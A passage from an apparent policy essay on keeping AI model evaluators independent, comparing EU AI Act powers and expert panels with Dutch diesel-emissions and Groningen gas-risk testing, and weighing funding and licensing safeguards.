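The Commission's powers separate who pays from who tests more clearly. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can therefore act on the results of outside testing, which neither TNO nor the Joint Research Centre (JRC) could do when they measured diesel emissions. But it has to choose to use its powers, and although it owned the JRC, it never asked it to look for illegal software in cars.

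A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt the Commission to act by sending it a formal alert about a model, and the Commission may appoint panel members as evaluators. Members must be independent of AI developers, publish their interests, and take instructions from no one. But the Commission selects the panel, so members who are independent of companies may still owe their position to the body they are supposed to alert.

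The Act also requires the Commission to designate at least one testing support structure for AI, which would test systems when authorities ask and give those authorities independent technical advice. An applied research institute could do this well because it would be working for an authority with legal powers and would not need the developers' business. It would still have to keep this work separate from any contracts with the same developers.

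### Dependence on ministers

One objection to all of these public arrangements is that a laboratory freed from companies will depend on politicians instead. Groningen supports this objection, because the government wanted the gas as much as the company did. Extraction earned the state about €363 billion over 60 years. In testimony reported by DutchNews (2022), Jan de Jong, a former head of the mining regulator, criticised the minister, Henk Kamp, for failing to follow the regulator's urgent advice in 2013 to reduce extraction. The regulator was a public body and gave an unwelcome warning, but the minister could ignore it.

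TNO's appointment did not fully solve this. Until regular extraction ended in October 2023, the ministry that commissioned the risk assessment also decided each year how the field would operate. It could have asked TNO to calculate only the options it preferred. But according to TNO's *Public SHRA Groningen*, the government publishes the letter telling TNO what it expects, along with the advice from TNO, the regulator and the expert panel. Outsiders can therefore see whether a minister narrows the question or rejects the advice.

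They can also use the evidence without the minister's help. From 2014, local and regional authorities joined others in appealing against every decision on how much gas to extract, and the parliamentary committee judged this fairly successful. An AI evaluation could have a similar effect if people outside the government could read it and had a right to go to court. They could not use a secret report to a minister in this way, even if the tester were honest.

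Mixed funding is another possible safeguard. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Separate committees, independent of both funders, oversee and review its research. If one funder dislikes a result, the other may still want to know it. Mixed funding works less well when both funders have the same interest, as in Groningen, and as may happen when a government backs a national AI company.

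Control over licences can also put pressure on an evaluator. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would leave licensing to CAISI, whose senior staff were reportedly due to move to the White House. An evaluator in that position might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed the administration. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company disputed the danger and said it had seen almost none of the evidence. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, pointed out that the country had no neutral way to settle the argument. An evaluator that depended on either the government or Anthropic would not have been neutral.

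Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the licensing body could be outside government, which would protect it from political changes and public-sector pay limits. A fee fixed in law would give evaluators similar protection, because a minister could not cut it in the next budget. Parliament could still repeal the fee, but would have to do so in public.
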